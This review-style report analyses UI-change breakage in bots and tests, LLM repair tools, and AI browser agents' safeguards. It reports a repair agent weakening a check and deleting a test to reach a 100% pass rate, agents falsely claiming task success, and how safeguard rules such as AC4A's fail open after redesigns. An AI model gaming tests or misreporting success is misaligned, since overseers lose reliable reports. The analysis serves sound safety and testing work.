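A company whose bot uses a supplier's website usually can't go back to the old version for comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested repair without the old version, on the 98 scripts that had failed again on live websites in early 2025. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the script, the error messages, the failed line, a screenshot with numbered boxes around the page's elements, and a list of those elements. The model could propose up to five fixes for each script, and the researchers counted a success if any of them got the script past the failed step.

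| Cause of the failure | Scripts | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental interface update | 50 | 46 |
| Fragile or ambiguous locator | 24 | 19 |
| Changed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Test data out of date | 5 | 5 |
| Six other causes | 7 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report 81 fixes in total (82.7%), one more than the sum of their figures for each cause. The model fixed neither of the two scripts that failed to wait for related elements. It also failed on the only script for each of five other causes: an element that Selenium treated as ready too early, duplicate elements, nested shadow DOMs, an unexpected pop-up and third-party content. Some of these are timing problems, which are hard to see in a single screenshot. But seven scripts are too few to conclude that language models can't repair such failures, and the researchers tested only one model and ran the trial once.

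The 82.7% can also include wrong repairs, because a script that should choose an economy fare may get past the failed step by clicking "Business". The figure covers only one broken step per script. If a script has two broken steps and the model has an independent 82.7% chance of fixing each, it fixes both only 68% of the time.

Allowing five attempts makes sense for a test, because a developer can choose among the proposed fixes. A bot that tries five fixes on live records could click four wrong buttons before it finds the right one. The success rate on the first attempt would matter more for a bot, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

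### What UiPath's and Playwright's tools may change

Commercial tools differ in what they may change and in whether a person has to agree. The makers' documentation describes two of them as follows:

| | UiPath's Healing Agent | Playwright's healer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible repairs | Selectors, delays, handling of pop-ups | Locators, waits, test data, assertions and expected values |
| Approval | Recommendations only, until an administrator switches on self-healing | No approval step during the repair |
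| Record | Recommendations for each job, a debug file, dashboards | Edited test code with comments |

UiPath's Healing Agent can combine several repairs. The company's *What is Healing Agent?* gives the example of closing an overlay, adjusting a selector and then waiting for the page to load. The same mechanism repairs both tests and working bots.

According to UiPath's *Default settings*, the tool is on by default for new processes but only makes recommendations until an administrator enables self-healing, after which it applies them while the bot is running. UiPath's *Governance* describes further limits, such as restricting the tool to certain applications or web addresses and preventing it from dismissing security pop-ups. The last limit matters because a security pop-up may be there to stop the bot.

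Developers can also turn the tool off for a single step or limit that step to recommendations, according to UiPath's *Setup*. A company could allow automatic repair where a bot opens a report and forbid it where the bot sends a payment. This seems better than one setting for the whole bot, because the harm from a wrong match depends on the step.

According to UiPath's *Prerequisites*, users can see the recommendations for each job in Orchestrator, the program that manages the bots, and developers can import a debug file into their editor. Somebody has to act on these records, especially on UiPath's Community plan, where each repair uses credits from a monthly pool and repairs stop when the pool is empty. A bot that needs the same repair on every run could work for three weeks and then fail until the next month.

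*Playwright Agents* (O'Brien, 2025) introduced Playwright's healer in October 2025 as part of version 1.56. The healer replays the failing steps, looks for equivalent elements or routes on the current page, edits the test and reruns it until it passes or reaches a limit. According to Playwright, the result is either a passing test or, if the healer classifies the function as broken, a skipped one.

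The healer's instruction file, *playwright-test-healer*, allows it to fix assertions and expected values as well as locators. The healer must not ask the user questions and should "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test". If a test keeps failing and the healer is confident that the test is correct, it should mark the test to be skipped and add a comment about what is happening.

A correct test that keeps failing has probably found a bug. Skipping it with a comment that records the finding is better than weakening it, but a skipped test won't fail in later runs, so the bug may go unnoticed unless someone reads the comment. The post *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* on debbie.codes presents skipping as a way to save time and frustration, which is true only if someone follows up.

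A team can still review the healer's edits like any other code change, or use the healer only for advice. In a test automation course by Applitools, the instructor shows the healer adding a comment that recommends a corrected locator and leaving the edit to the developer.

A repair tool can still save time when a person reviews every repair. If a manual repair takes 15 minutes, as it did for Hammoudi, and 83% of the tool's proposals are right, the tool saves about 12 minutes per breakage on average, before review. It therefore saves time overall as long as a review takes less than about 12 minutes. None of these trials timed such reviews, but comparing the old and new screens for a renamed button should take a minute or two.

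### A weakened check and a deleted test

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an unsupervised repair loop can do to a test suite. Lee studied a system that tested a prototype of a large business application, with several hundred changing elements on each screen. Five agents divided the work of selecting functions to test, planning, writing and running the tests, and repairing those that failed. The repair agent could inspect the page, check locators and look up similar past failures.

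Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports and ran individual tests 636 times, of which 204 runs passed. Lee sorted the reports into ten "scenario families", or groups of related tests:

| Scenario family | Reports | Most repair attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 6 | 0 | Passed without repair |
| Basic interaction | 11 | 1 | Passed |
| Status transitions | 11 | 1 | Passed |
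| Tab and refresh | 28 | 4 | Passed |
| Detail and refresh | 40 | 6 | Passed |
| Advanced features | 34 | 5 | Passed after the agent weakened a check |
| Selection and navigation | 45 | 7 | Passed after the agent deleted one of two tests |
| Tab and errors | 6 | 0 | Never passed |
| Detail and refresh, early run | 6 | 0 | Never passed |
| No runnable test | 113 | 16 | Never ran |

The weakened check originally required a value of exactly 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the agent replaced it with a check that accepts any value that isn't empty or zero, so the test would have passed if the page had shown 3, 500 or the word "Error". Lee writes that this hid a defect, but gives no evidence that the application was wrong. Its developers may have changed the correct value to 6, for instance. Even then, the right repair would have been to expect 6, because the agent's check would still accept wrong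 values.

In the selection and navigation family, the agent failed several times to repair a test that opened a page from a particular starting point. On the seventh attempt it removed the test. The final report then showed that 100% of tests had passed, but this counted only the remaining tests.

Lee reports that seven of the ten families converged, meaning that all their remaining tests eventually passed, or five if the weakened and deleted tests don't count. The table shows that all six families in which the agent had runnable tests and tried to repair them ended with a perfect pass rate, but in two of them the agent had lowered the standard. The pass rate alone would not distinguish these two from the other four.

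The 113 reports without a runnable test make up 38% of the total, but they came from one long breakdown near the end of the study. This makes 38% a poor estimate of how often other systems would fail this way. During the breakdown, the planning agent kept producing sensible plans, but the system could not extract any code from the writing agent's answers. A simple check for a test file would have stopped the loop after the first few failures. Even among the 187 reports with runnable tests, only 42 ended in success.

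Lee studied one prototype, classified all the results alone and did not publish the logs, so the study can't show how often repair agents elsewhere weaken or delete tests. The two incidents are still informative because they don't depend on an unusual software fault, since an agent that can edit assertions and remove tests can easily make any suite pass.

### Why passing is the wrong target

The repair agent's only feedback was the result of the next run. When a check for the value 5 fails, the application may have a bug, its developers may have changed the correct value, or the test may have been wrong from the start. Each case calls for a different response, but the failed run looks much the same in all three, and the test doesn't record why the value should be 5. Weakening the check makes the test pass in every case.

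People also weaken checks to get a test to pass. Joseph's tests add a product to a shopping cart, but on a simulated iPhone the cart did not always keep it. On that device, the tests therefore accept the shop's confirmation pop-up as success instead of checking the cart. Joseph blames the way the automated browser handles session cookies. That may be correct, and Joseph wrote the reason down, so a colleague can question it. But this test, which counts towards Joseph's reported pass rate of 100%, would no longer detect the problem if the shop did lose iPhone users' carts.

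One remedy is to record what a test does before it breaks. *Intent-Preserving Test Repair* (Li, d'Amorim and Orso, 2019) applies this to unit tests, which call a small part of a program directly instead of going through the screen. In the paper's example, a test sets up a particular kind of lookup table and checks that the program converts a special character correctly. A new version of the program blocks the line that sets up the table. Deleting that line makes the test pass, but the test no longer covers that kind of table. Supplying the table another way also makes the test pass, and it preserves the test's purpose.

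The repair tool TRIP looks inside the program to distinguish repairs that preserve a test's purpose from those that don't. It runs the original test on the old version and records the conditions that determined which parts of the code ran. It then does the same for each candidate repair on the new version and ranks the candidates by how similar their conditions are to the original ones. TRIP found a repair that preserved the test's purpose for 72 of 91 broken tests and ranked one first for 63 (69%), so a developer still has to check its top recommendation.

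TRIP needs the code for both versions of the program, which a team that automates a supplier's website doesn't have. Lee proposes a simpler rule that doesn't need the code, in which the system compares the tests before and after each repair and sends the change to a person if an assertion has changed or the number of tests has fallen. Lee reports no trial of this rule, but it would have caught both incidents. It would not catch a new locator that points to the wrong button, because the assertions and the number of tests stay the same.

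Page objects can help enforce part of this rule because they keep locators in separate files from the assertions. A team could let the repair tool edit only the locator files. If the tool then chose the wrong button, the original assertions might still expose the mistake. Bots often have no assertions, and page-structure rules in safeguards have none, so anyone who lets a tool repair these automatically needs another way to check that the new locator points to the right element.

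## How AI agents cope when the interface changes

A script usually stops when it can't find a button, but an AI agent (here, a language model that operates a browser or phone to carry out a task) can look for another way to continue. If it finds one, it can still click a button that a safeguard rule no longer matches because the interface has changed.

AI agents can adapt to interface changes because they don't depend on a stored locator. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents the page's current HTML, recent screenshots and a history of earlier actions at every step. The agent then wrote a new locator, such as "the button containing the text Submit", or used screen coordinates if locators kept failing. A renamed class matters little because the agent reads the new name before it acts.

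Studies from 2026 suggest that agents often keep working after interface changes that would stop a script, but behave less predictably. None of these studies ran a script and an agent on the same changed page, so the evidence is indirect.

### Six versions of the same website

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on the BBC's, and a shop with products from Amazon. Each has six versions, five that imitate web design from about 2000 to 2025 and one with a minimal design. The articles and products stay the same, so only the interface differs. The researchers wrote 231 goals, such as finding out how many sound bars cost less than $150, which makes 1,386 tasks across the six versions. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

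Some agents read the page as HTML or as an accessibility tree. Others worked from a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on each version:

| Model and what it received | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (newest) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, HTML | 28.8 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 26.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
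| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

The two Qwen-3 VL rows show the same model, given either HTML or screenshots. Its scores on the best and worst site versions are 7.4 points apart with HTML and 18.8 points apart with screenshots. Ishmam and Marino think this is because the look of a site changes more than its underlying code. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, for example, the search box is at the bottom of a long page, so it is hard to find on a screenshot, but the HTML is short and simple. The goals also favour text, since an agent can reach about three quarters of them without seeing images or layout.

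The versions differ far more than two successive releases of a normal website would. Ishmam and Marino note that a sequence of actions recorded on one version won't work on another, so an ordinary script would fail. The text-based agents mostly did about equally well across versions.

The small models did badly on all six versions, though. They are openly available, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the best untrained one completed 29.2% of the tasks. The paper has only indirect evidence on a stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the training tasks so that the small models could learn from its runs, and it completed 757 of 768 (98.6%) across all six versions. It followed written plans that people had refined on a single version, so those plans also worked on the other versions, where recorded clicks would not have. But GPT-5 also received the correct answers in advance, so its completion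 rate is a poor measure of its ability. In an informal trial with unrefined plans, it completed 60–70%.

Ishmam and Marino also report that one untrained model, Qwen-3 4B, had a "flip rate" of 75%, meaning that it reached 75% of the goals on at least one version but not on all of them. They take such flips as a sign that the version caused the failure, but chance could produce about the same rate. An agent that succeeds at random on 20% of its attempts, about this model's success rate, would flip on 74% of the goals (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶) even if all six versions were identical.

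### Agents trained on a single version

Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on successful runs from different versions and then tested it on all six:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
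| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training the agent on version 1 raised its success rate on that version by one point but halved it on version 5. Training made the agent a little more like a script, since it worked best on the pages it had learned from and got worse as they changed.

Training on five versions helped on every version, including version 6, which the model had not seen. However, this model also had about five times as many examples to learn from, so the gain may come partly from the number of examples rather than their variety. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its own software should at least retest it after each redesign, since an agent that did well before may now do worse than one that was never fine-tuned.

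### Moved buttons, pop-ups and double clicks

Bai and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated ten websites, among them a shop, a calendar and an email program, and wrote 149 tasks. Each of eight models attempted every task once on the normal site and once under each of six disturbances. A program checked the page after every action to see which milestones, or checkpoints, the agent had reached. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

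| Disturbance | Checkpoints passed | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 62 |
| Messier DOM: split text, changed attributes, hidden and decoy elements | 50% | 64 |
| Resized text, rotated and shifted elements | 46% | 64 |
| Clicks and text entries that fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% | 67 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% | 87 |
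| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26% | 91 |

The messier DOM, which most resembles the incidental updates that broke so many of Zhang and colleagues' scripts, lowered the agents' scores by only four points. Moving and rotating elements lowered them by eight.

The agents coped much worse when a familiar action stopped working. Under the double-click rule, a single click only selected the button. People noticed this and finished every task in about eight steps. The agents often kept clicking, and one repeated an identical action 92 times in a row, using up almost all of its 100 permitted steps. Even when the page explained the rule, the agents' score fell by more than 40%. A script would fail here too, but it would usually stop at the next missing element.

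Even on undisturbed sites, the agents scored low for models of this strength. They averaged 62 steps where people needed seven, and they repeated an action in 58% of runs. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the software that connected the models to the browser. The drops in score between conditions are more informative than the scores, but they could also change with better software or newer models.

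### Reporting success that didn't happen

An agent normally decides for itself when a task is finished. Bai and colleagues compared these decisions with what had happened on the page. The agents overestimated their success even on normal sites, and the double-click rule made this much worse. In the worst case, the agents claimed 5.3 successes for every real one, so at least 81% of the claims were false.

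False claims of success also occur with newer models. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six Russian-language websites that log what a visitor does, such as which ticket they choose. A task counts as done only if the log contains all the required events. The researchers tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use a browser. One combination reported all 152 tasks as finished, but only 59% of them had all the required events in the log.

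The 152 tasks would suit a study of interface change well, because 87 of them are variants that replace a single control, such as a pop-up calendar with a text box for the date, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. But the published scores combine the variants with the originals, so readers can't tell from them whether changing a control makes false claims more common.

An agent's false claim that it finished a task is harder to notice than a script that stops and logs an error. After a redesign, anyone relying on an agent has to check the result directly, for example by opening the record the agent was supposed to change.

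### Different routes and unsafe actions

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of disturbances. The 42 kinds include pop-ups, slow loading, misleading labels, fake search bars and, on phones, incoming calls and font size changes. Many are everyday nuisances rather than interface updates. The researchers added them to saved copies of real websites and to five Android apps, covering 207 tasks in total.

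Seven agent programs attempted the tasks, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had three tries at each task, with at most ten steps per try, and a task counted as completed if any try succeeded. Every program did worse with the disturbances. Among those that use websites, Self-Operating Computer did best, completing 85.6% of tasks under normal conditions and 71.4% with disturbances, while WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. On phones, two programs each completed 14 of the 35 tasks (40%) under normal conditions. With disturbances, one completed nine and the other three. All four of these programs use the same model, so the software around a model has a large effect on how well it handles disturbances.

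Counting the best of three tries also makes the agents look more dependable than they are. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each try completes 87.5% of tasks by this measure, but fails half the time when users run it only once per task.

Wu and colleagues also listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task, and had GPT-5.5 judge from the recorded runs whether any had occurred. In a pilot study, its safety verdicts agreed with people's in 97% of cases. The share of safe runs fell for all seven programs. It fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and from 100% to 54.3% for one of the phone programs. An agent that keeps going after something unexpected can therefore do harm that a script that had stopped could not.

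Even when an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, it often took a different route. The researchers measured the difference by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into the other, then dividing by the length of the undisturbed run. The average for these pairs was 0.81, or about four edits for an undisturbed run of five steps. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation, since an agent may also take different routes on two visits to an unchanged page.

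An agent can take a different route and still complete its task. Self-Operating Computer strayed furthest from its normal routes but completed the most tasks, probably because it kept trying other ways to reach the goal. However, a team that watches an agent complete a task once can't assume that it will click the same buttons after the next update.

### A bot and an agent on the same medical portal

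The most direct comparison of a bot with an agent comes from a Brazilian medical practice. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated the job of downloading mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. They built a bot with Playwright and an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, one week apart:

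| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which files to download | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Correct reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate files downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The bot was about 13 times as fast as the agent, cost about a sixth as much, and was more accurate and consistent. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same. Schulz and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They found that the bot made its five errors because it sometimes read the wrong part of the page or a part that was still loading. The errors stopped once they corrected this.

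The website's layout did not change during the study, so the trial could not test whether the agent would adapt to changes, which is the main reason for choosing one. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their preference for the bot to stable interfaces. Their agent might also have adapted less than others would, because it left the downloading to fixed code. That code, like the bot's, could have failed if the laboratory had changed how it delivers reports.

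The agent costs about $0.16 more per report than the bot. If each bot repair costs $50 and the agent never needs repair, the agent is cheaper only if website changes break the bot more than once every 320 reports, roughly. Each round had 71 reports, so 320 reports is over four rounds, and a practice of this size could save money with the agent if the website changed often. The saving would have to be weighed against the reports the agent misses, which could matter more in a clinic than the repair bill.

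## Agent safeguards that depend on page structure: where the comparison holds and where it fails

An agent can keep working after a page is redesigned, even if its safeguard still has rules for the old page. When a rule matches nothing, a safeguard that fails open allows the action, and one that fails closed blocks it. Published designs differ on which default to use, and some use both.

### What existing designs do when a rule matches nothing

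*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents that use either programming interfaces or a browser. The user grants permissions, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. For each web page, a configuration file identifies elements with CSS-like locators and lists the data behind each element and whether using it counts as reading, writing or creating. Whenever the page changes, the system compares it with this file and puts a dark box over every listed element that the agent has no permission for.

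An element that matches no locator needs no permission and stays visible, so AC4A fails open on web pages. It works this way because a page can have thousands of elements, most of them headings, logos and navigation that need no protection. For programming interfaces, Sharma and Grossman suggest that the conservative choice is to require broad permissions for any unmapped call, which blocks it for most agents. The same gap in the mapping could therefore block an agent that uses the programming interface and let through one that uses the browser.

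Sharma and Grossman call maintaining these mappings the most significant practical limitation of AC4A. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook's calendar without help from Microsoft, but warn that such a configuration can go out of date when the application's DOM changes.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system designed to keep text by outsiders, such as reviews and emails, away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, because such text could contain instructions. SA-CUA masks a page by blacking out all its content and then uncovering the parts that its rules recognise as the site operator's own. One rule, for example, uncovers everything inside a navigation bar with the class `s-topbar`. If developers rename that class, the bar stays black, and SA-CUA refuses clicks on anything black. If it can't build a mask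 at all, it tries three more times and then ends the task.

Missing rules therefore make an agent less useful, and the loss is already large when the rules are new. Depending on which language model wrote the rules, SA-CUA masked between 56% and 77% of the trusted elements on web pages. In a set of 99 harmless tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna completed 49.5% with SA-CUA and 91.9% without it.

Masking doesn't have to lower an agent's success rate this much. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 53.6% on 400 tasks with its masking system, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent. However, the security guarantee assumes that the system has labelled all untrusted content correctly, and an outdated label would violate that assumption.

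SA-CUA can also reveal too much if a rule matches the wrong region. Seip and colleagues tested this by applying rules from one page to another page of the same site. No free text by outsiders became visible when both pages had the same type of address, such as two forum posts, but 4.8% of it did when the types differed. This is the closest available evidence on how a redesign might affect the rules, since the page structure changed and the rules didn't. However, two types of page may differ more than two versions of one page.

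SA-CUA picks its stored rules by web address and writes new ones only if it has none for that address, so a redesign that keeps the addresses would leave the old rules in force. Two checks limit the harm from outdated rules. SA-CUA drops any rule that would uncover more than half of a page's elements, and it hides text in a trusted region if the same text also appears in an untrusted one.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) relies on the website's owner to add the attribute `data-untrusted="true"` to each element with outside content. A script then masks these elements, including any that appear after the page has loaded. Everything without the attribute stays visible, so if a developer forgets to add it to a new comment section, the agent can see the comments. Seip and colleagues had language models write the rules for both this masking approach and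 their own. With those rules, the masking approach masked only about 5% of the trusted elements but left 37–44% of the outsiders' free text visible. A site's own developers would presumably label their pages more accurately.

### Safeguards that depend less on the page

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most locators by filtering the requests that the browser sends to a website. Placing an order sends a request to the shop whatever the button is called, so renaming the button doesn't affect the filter. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, list the relevant requests in an "agent sitemap", and policies then allow them, deny them or attach conditions. CELLMATE blocks unrelated websites by default. If a site's sitemap is incomplete or wrong, however, the agent has only the protection it would have without CELLMATE.

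Some conditions still depend on the page. To enforce a spending limit on Amazon, CELLMATE has to read the order total from the checkout page, and its example locator takes the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line above the total, the fourth line might be the shipping cost, and a $400 order with $6 shipping would then pass a $50 limit.

If the locator found nothing, the outcome could depend on which empty value it returned, `null` or `undefined`. The limit is a JavaScript function, and a plain JavaScript comparison treats `null` as zero, which is below $50, so the order would go through. `undefined` would fail the same comparison and block the order. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give the total a fixed label, `sitemap-id="cart-total"`, which would survive a layout change as long as the developers keep it.

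WebGuard has no locators at all. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites, and people labelled each one as safe, low risk or high risk. The researchers then trained models to predict the label before an agent acts, so that the agent can pause and ask the user. Their most accurate model looks at a screenshot with the target element outlined:

| Test set | Correct labels | High-risk actions recognised |
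|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Unseen websites in familiar fields | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Little-visited websites | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Unseen fields (social media and entertainment) | 75.2% | 66.8% |

In familiar fields, the model did no worse on unseen websites than on ones it had seen. This suggests that a redesign would affect it little, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test the same site at two times. The model's weakness is that it misses between one in ten and one in three high-risk actions even without a redesign. Zheng and colleagues consider even one in twenty too many. Their model was small and dates from 2025, so a newer one might do better.

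### One calendar, two small changes

AC4A's published configuration for Outlook's work-week view contains three protective rules:

| Locator | What it covers | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| `div.ZlutZ` | The displayed events | Read, for the month on display |
| `span:contains('Save')` | The "Save" button | Write, for the event's start date |
| `span:contains('New event')` | The "New event" button | Create |

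Suppose a user allows the agent to read June 2026 and nothing else. The agent can see June's events, but if it moves to July, AC4A covers the events there. AC4A also covers "New event" and "Save".

Now suppose Microsoft renames the class `ZlutZ`. The first locator matches nothing, so AC4A treats the events as unprotected, and the agent can read July and every other month. The agent may also be able to delete events. The configuration has no rule for a "Delete" button, so AC4A won't cover one if Outlook shows it when somebody opens an event. Before the rename, the dark box hid the July events, which the agent would have to open first. The reading rule was therefore also protecting against deletion, though nobody could tell that from the rule itself.

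If Microsoft instead changes "Save" to "Done", July stays hidden, but the button becomes visible. The agent can then open an event in June, move it to another day and press "Done", although the user never gave it permission to write.

A browser test with the same locators would behave very differently:

| Change | Agent with permission to read June | Browser test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads June only | Passes |
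| `ZlutZ` renamed | Reads every month | Stops when it looks for the events |
| "Save" becomes "Done" | Can save changes to events | Stops when it tries to click "Save" |

AC4A works more like Selenium's command for finding all matching elements, for which an empty result is normal. An empty result is usually normal in AC4A too, since a calendar has no "Save" button until somebody opens an event. AC4A logs the accesses it allows or blocks, but an unmatched element needs no permission, so the log would probably show nothing unusual.

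Both changes are plausible. `ZlutZ` looks machine-generated, and Sharma and Grossman note that many sites randomise class names to deter scraping. For this reason they added locators based on text and stable attributes, but their Outlook file still uses a class for the events. The rule for "Save" could stop applying without a new release, because the button presumably has a different name when the user switches Outlook to German.

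A rule can also match the right element and still apply the wrong permission. AC4A determines an event's month from the first number in the "Start date" field. If the user switches to a format that puts the day first, 6 May 2026 appears as 06/05/2026, and AC4A reads it as 5 June. An agent with permission to change events in June could then change one in May.

Other changes would make the same file fail closed. AC4A reads the displayed month and year from two pieces of text on a button. If Microsoft swapped them, AC4A would require permission to read the month "2026" in the year "June". No sensible permission covers that, so the whole calendar would stay hidden and the user would soon notice.

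### Why a lapsed rule is harder to notice

Agent safeguards that depend on page structure fail for the same reason as browser tests and bots, but the consequences differ. Renaming a class breaks an AC4A rule as easily as a Selenium locator.

When Outlook's "Save" label changes to "Done", a rule that depends on the old label stops working, but a bot usually stops too, so the rule would have nothing to block. An agent can understand the new label and carry on, so it can still take the action the rule was meant to block. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases.

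A team also uses its tests far more often than an agent uses most of its safeguards. Every run of a test suite tries the locators on its path, but a rule against deleting events only matters when the agent is about to delete one. If that happens once every few months, the rule could be broken for most of that time, and the first sign might be a missing event. However, AC4A checks its locators whenever the page changes, so it could easily record when one matches nothing. Sharma and Grossman leave tools for validating configuration files to future work.

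Many safeguards also cover websites that belong to someone else. Microsoft has no reason to warn outside authors of AC4A files about a redesign, just as Facebook didn't warn Spotify's testers about its changes.

Several designs are meant to solve this by giving the job to the website's owner. AC4A accepts labels in the page's own code as an alternative to the configuration file. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which a site's owner lists what cooperative agents may click, and says it needs no "ongoing maintenance overhead".

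That is too optimistic for one of their own examples, a rule that agents must not click elements with the class `no-agent`. The rule works only if developers keep the class on the right elements, and Zhang and colleagues found that developers sometimes change even test attributes. The claim is fairer for another example, which requires human approval before an agent follows any link. Its locator, `*`, matches everything, so a redesign won't break it. A broad rule like this interrupts the agent more often but needs almost no upkeep.

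However, a single rule should outlast a whole script, since it may depend on only one element. A safeguard can also give each rule several locators and block whatever any of them matches. AC4A's file already allows several locators for the same permission. For example, the "Save" rule could recognise the button either by its label or by its place next to the "Start date" field, and it would fail only if both locators stopped matching the button.

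Failing closed should also make decay visible, because an agent that can't find a button fails its task and somebody complains. This works best when the safeguard rarely interferes with legitimate tasks. SA-CUA masked 56% of trusted web elements even with rules for the exact page, and 64% with rules from another page of the same type. If an agent already fails half of its tasks, its user is unlikely to notice a few more failures caused by a redesign.

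People may also respond to frequent blocking by loosening the safeguard. AC4A has a setting called "YOLO", in which a language model grants whatever permission is missing and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this setting isn't secure and recommend it only for experiments or cases where a log is enough. It would stop outdated rules from blocking the agent, but it would also remove the protection.

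Failing closed is still the better default for payments, deletions and private data, where a blocked task usually does less harm than a wrong action. It's harder to justify for a whole page, most of which is harmless.

### How many of fifty rules would lapse

No published study seems to have measured how agent safeguards decay. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that controls can "silently become stale" as interfaces change, and that they may decay faster than teams notice. It draws this lesson from related work and gives no rate.

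TIMEWARP has six versions of each website, so it would be well suited to testing how safeguards that depend on page structure handle interface changes. In the page statistics that Ishmam and Marino published, the encyclopedia's pages are about three levels deep in the oldest version and ten in the next, so most absolute paths would break. The shop's pages average four interactive elements in the sparsest version and 35 in the fullest, so a list of rules written for the sparsest version would have no entries for most of the controls in the fullest.

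Until somebody runs such a study, the best substitute is the estimate from Zhang and colleagues' scripts, in which a single step had an 84% to 92% chance of still working after six months. If safeguard rules last as long as those steps, 8% to 16% of them would be expected to lapse in that time, or 4 to 8 rules out of 50.

Fifty rules is a modest number. SA-CUA used about 13 per web page, so 50 would cover roughly four types of page. The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

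- Each rule depends on one element. AC4A's rule for the displayed events depends on two, because it also has to read the month from a button.
- The protected sites change as often as the 120 popular websites in the study. An internal application may change much less.
- The survival rate per step is roughly right, despite the simplifications behind it.
- Only existing rules count. A new "Delete" button that never had a rule is just as unprotected, but it doesn't appear in the estimate.

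The average holds even if the 50 rules don't lapse independently, and they will probably lapse in groups. One redesign might disable 15 rules in a day, and then no more might lapse for a year. Six months without a lapse therefore doesn't show that a team's rules are unusually durable.

A second locator for each rule could help a lot. If each locator has a 16% chance of lapsing and the two are independent, both lapse in 2.6% of cases. In a set of 50 rules, about one would lapse instead of eight. A redesign often changes several properties of an element at once, so both locators can lapse together, and the real number would be between one and eight.

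The harm also depends on how long a lapsed rule goes unnoticed. The next table measures this in "rule-weeks" (one rule not working for one week). It assumes that lapses are spread evenly over six months and that the team repairs each one as soon as a check finds it.

| How often the team checks | If 4 rules lapse | If 8 rules lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after six months | 52 rule-weeks | 104 rule-weeks |
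| Monthly | 9 | 17 |
| Weekly | 2 | 4 |
| Daily | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Eight repairs take about two hours at the 15 minutes or so that Hammoudi needed per breakage. Finding the lapsed rules by hand takes much longer. If a person needs one minute per rule, checking 50 rules every week for six months takes almost 22 hours, so it makes sense to automate the checks before the repairs.

Without any checks, between 84% and 92% of the rules would still work after six months. WebGuard recognised 90% of high-risk actions on websites it had never seen. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an unchecked list of rules could lose much of its advantage over a trained classifier within six months.

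### What the upkeep involves

Each set of rules needs a named owner who can see which rules match and has the authority to pause the agent. Naming an owner in a policy is not enough. At GSA, the people responsible for checking the bots had no access to the logs. The owner also needs a list of the websites and pages the rules cover, to know what to check after a redesign.

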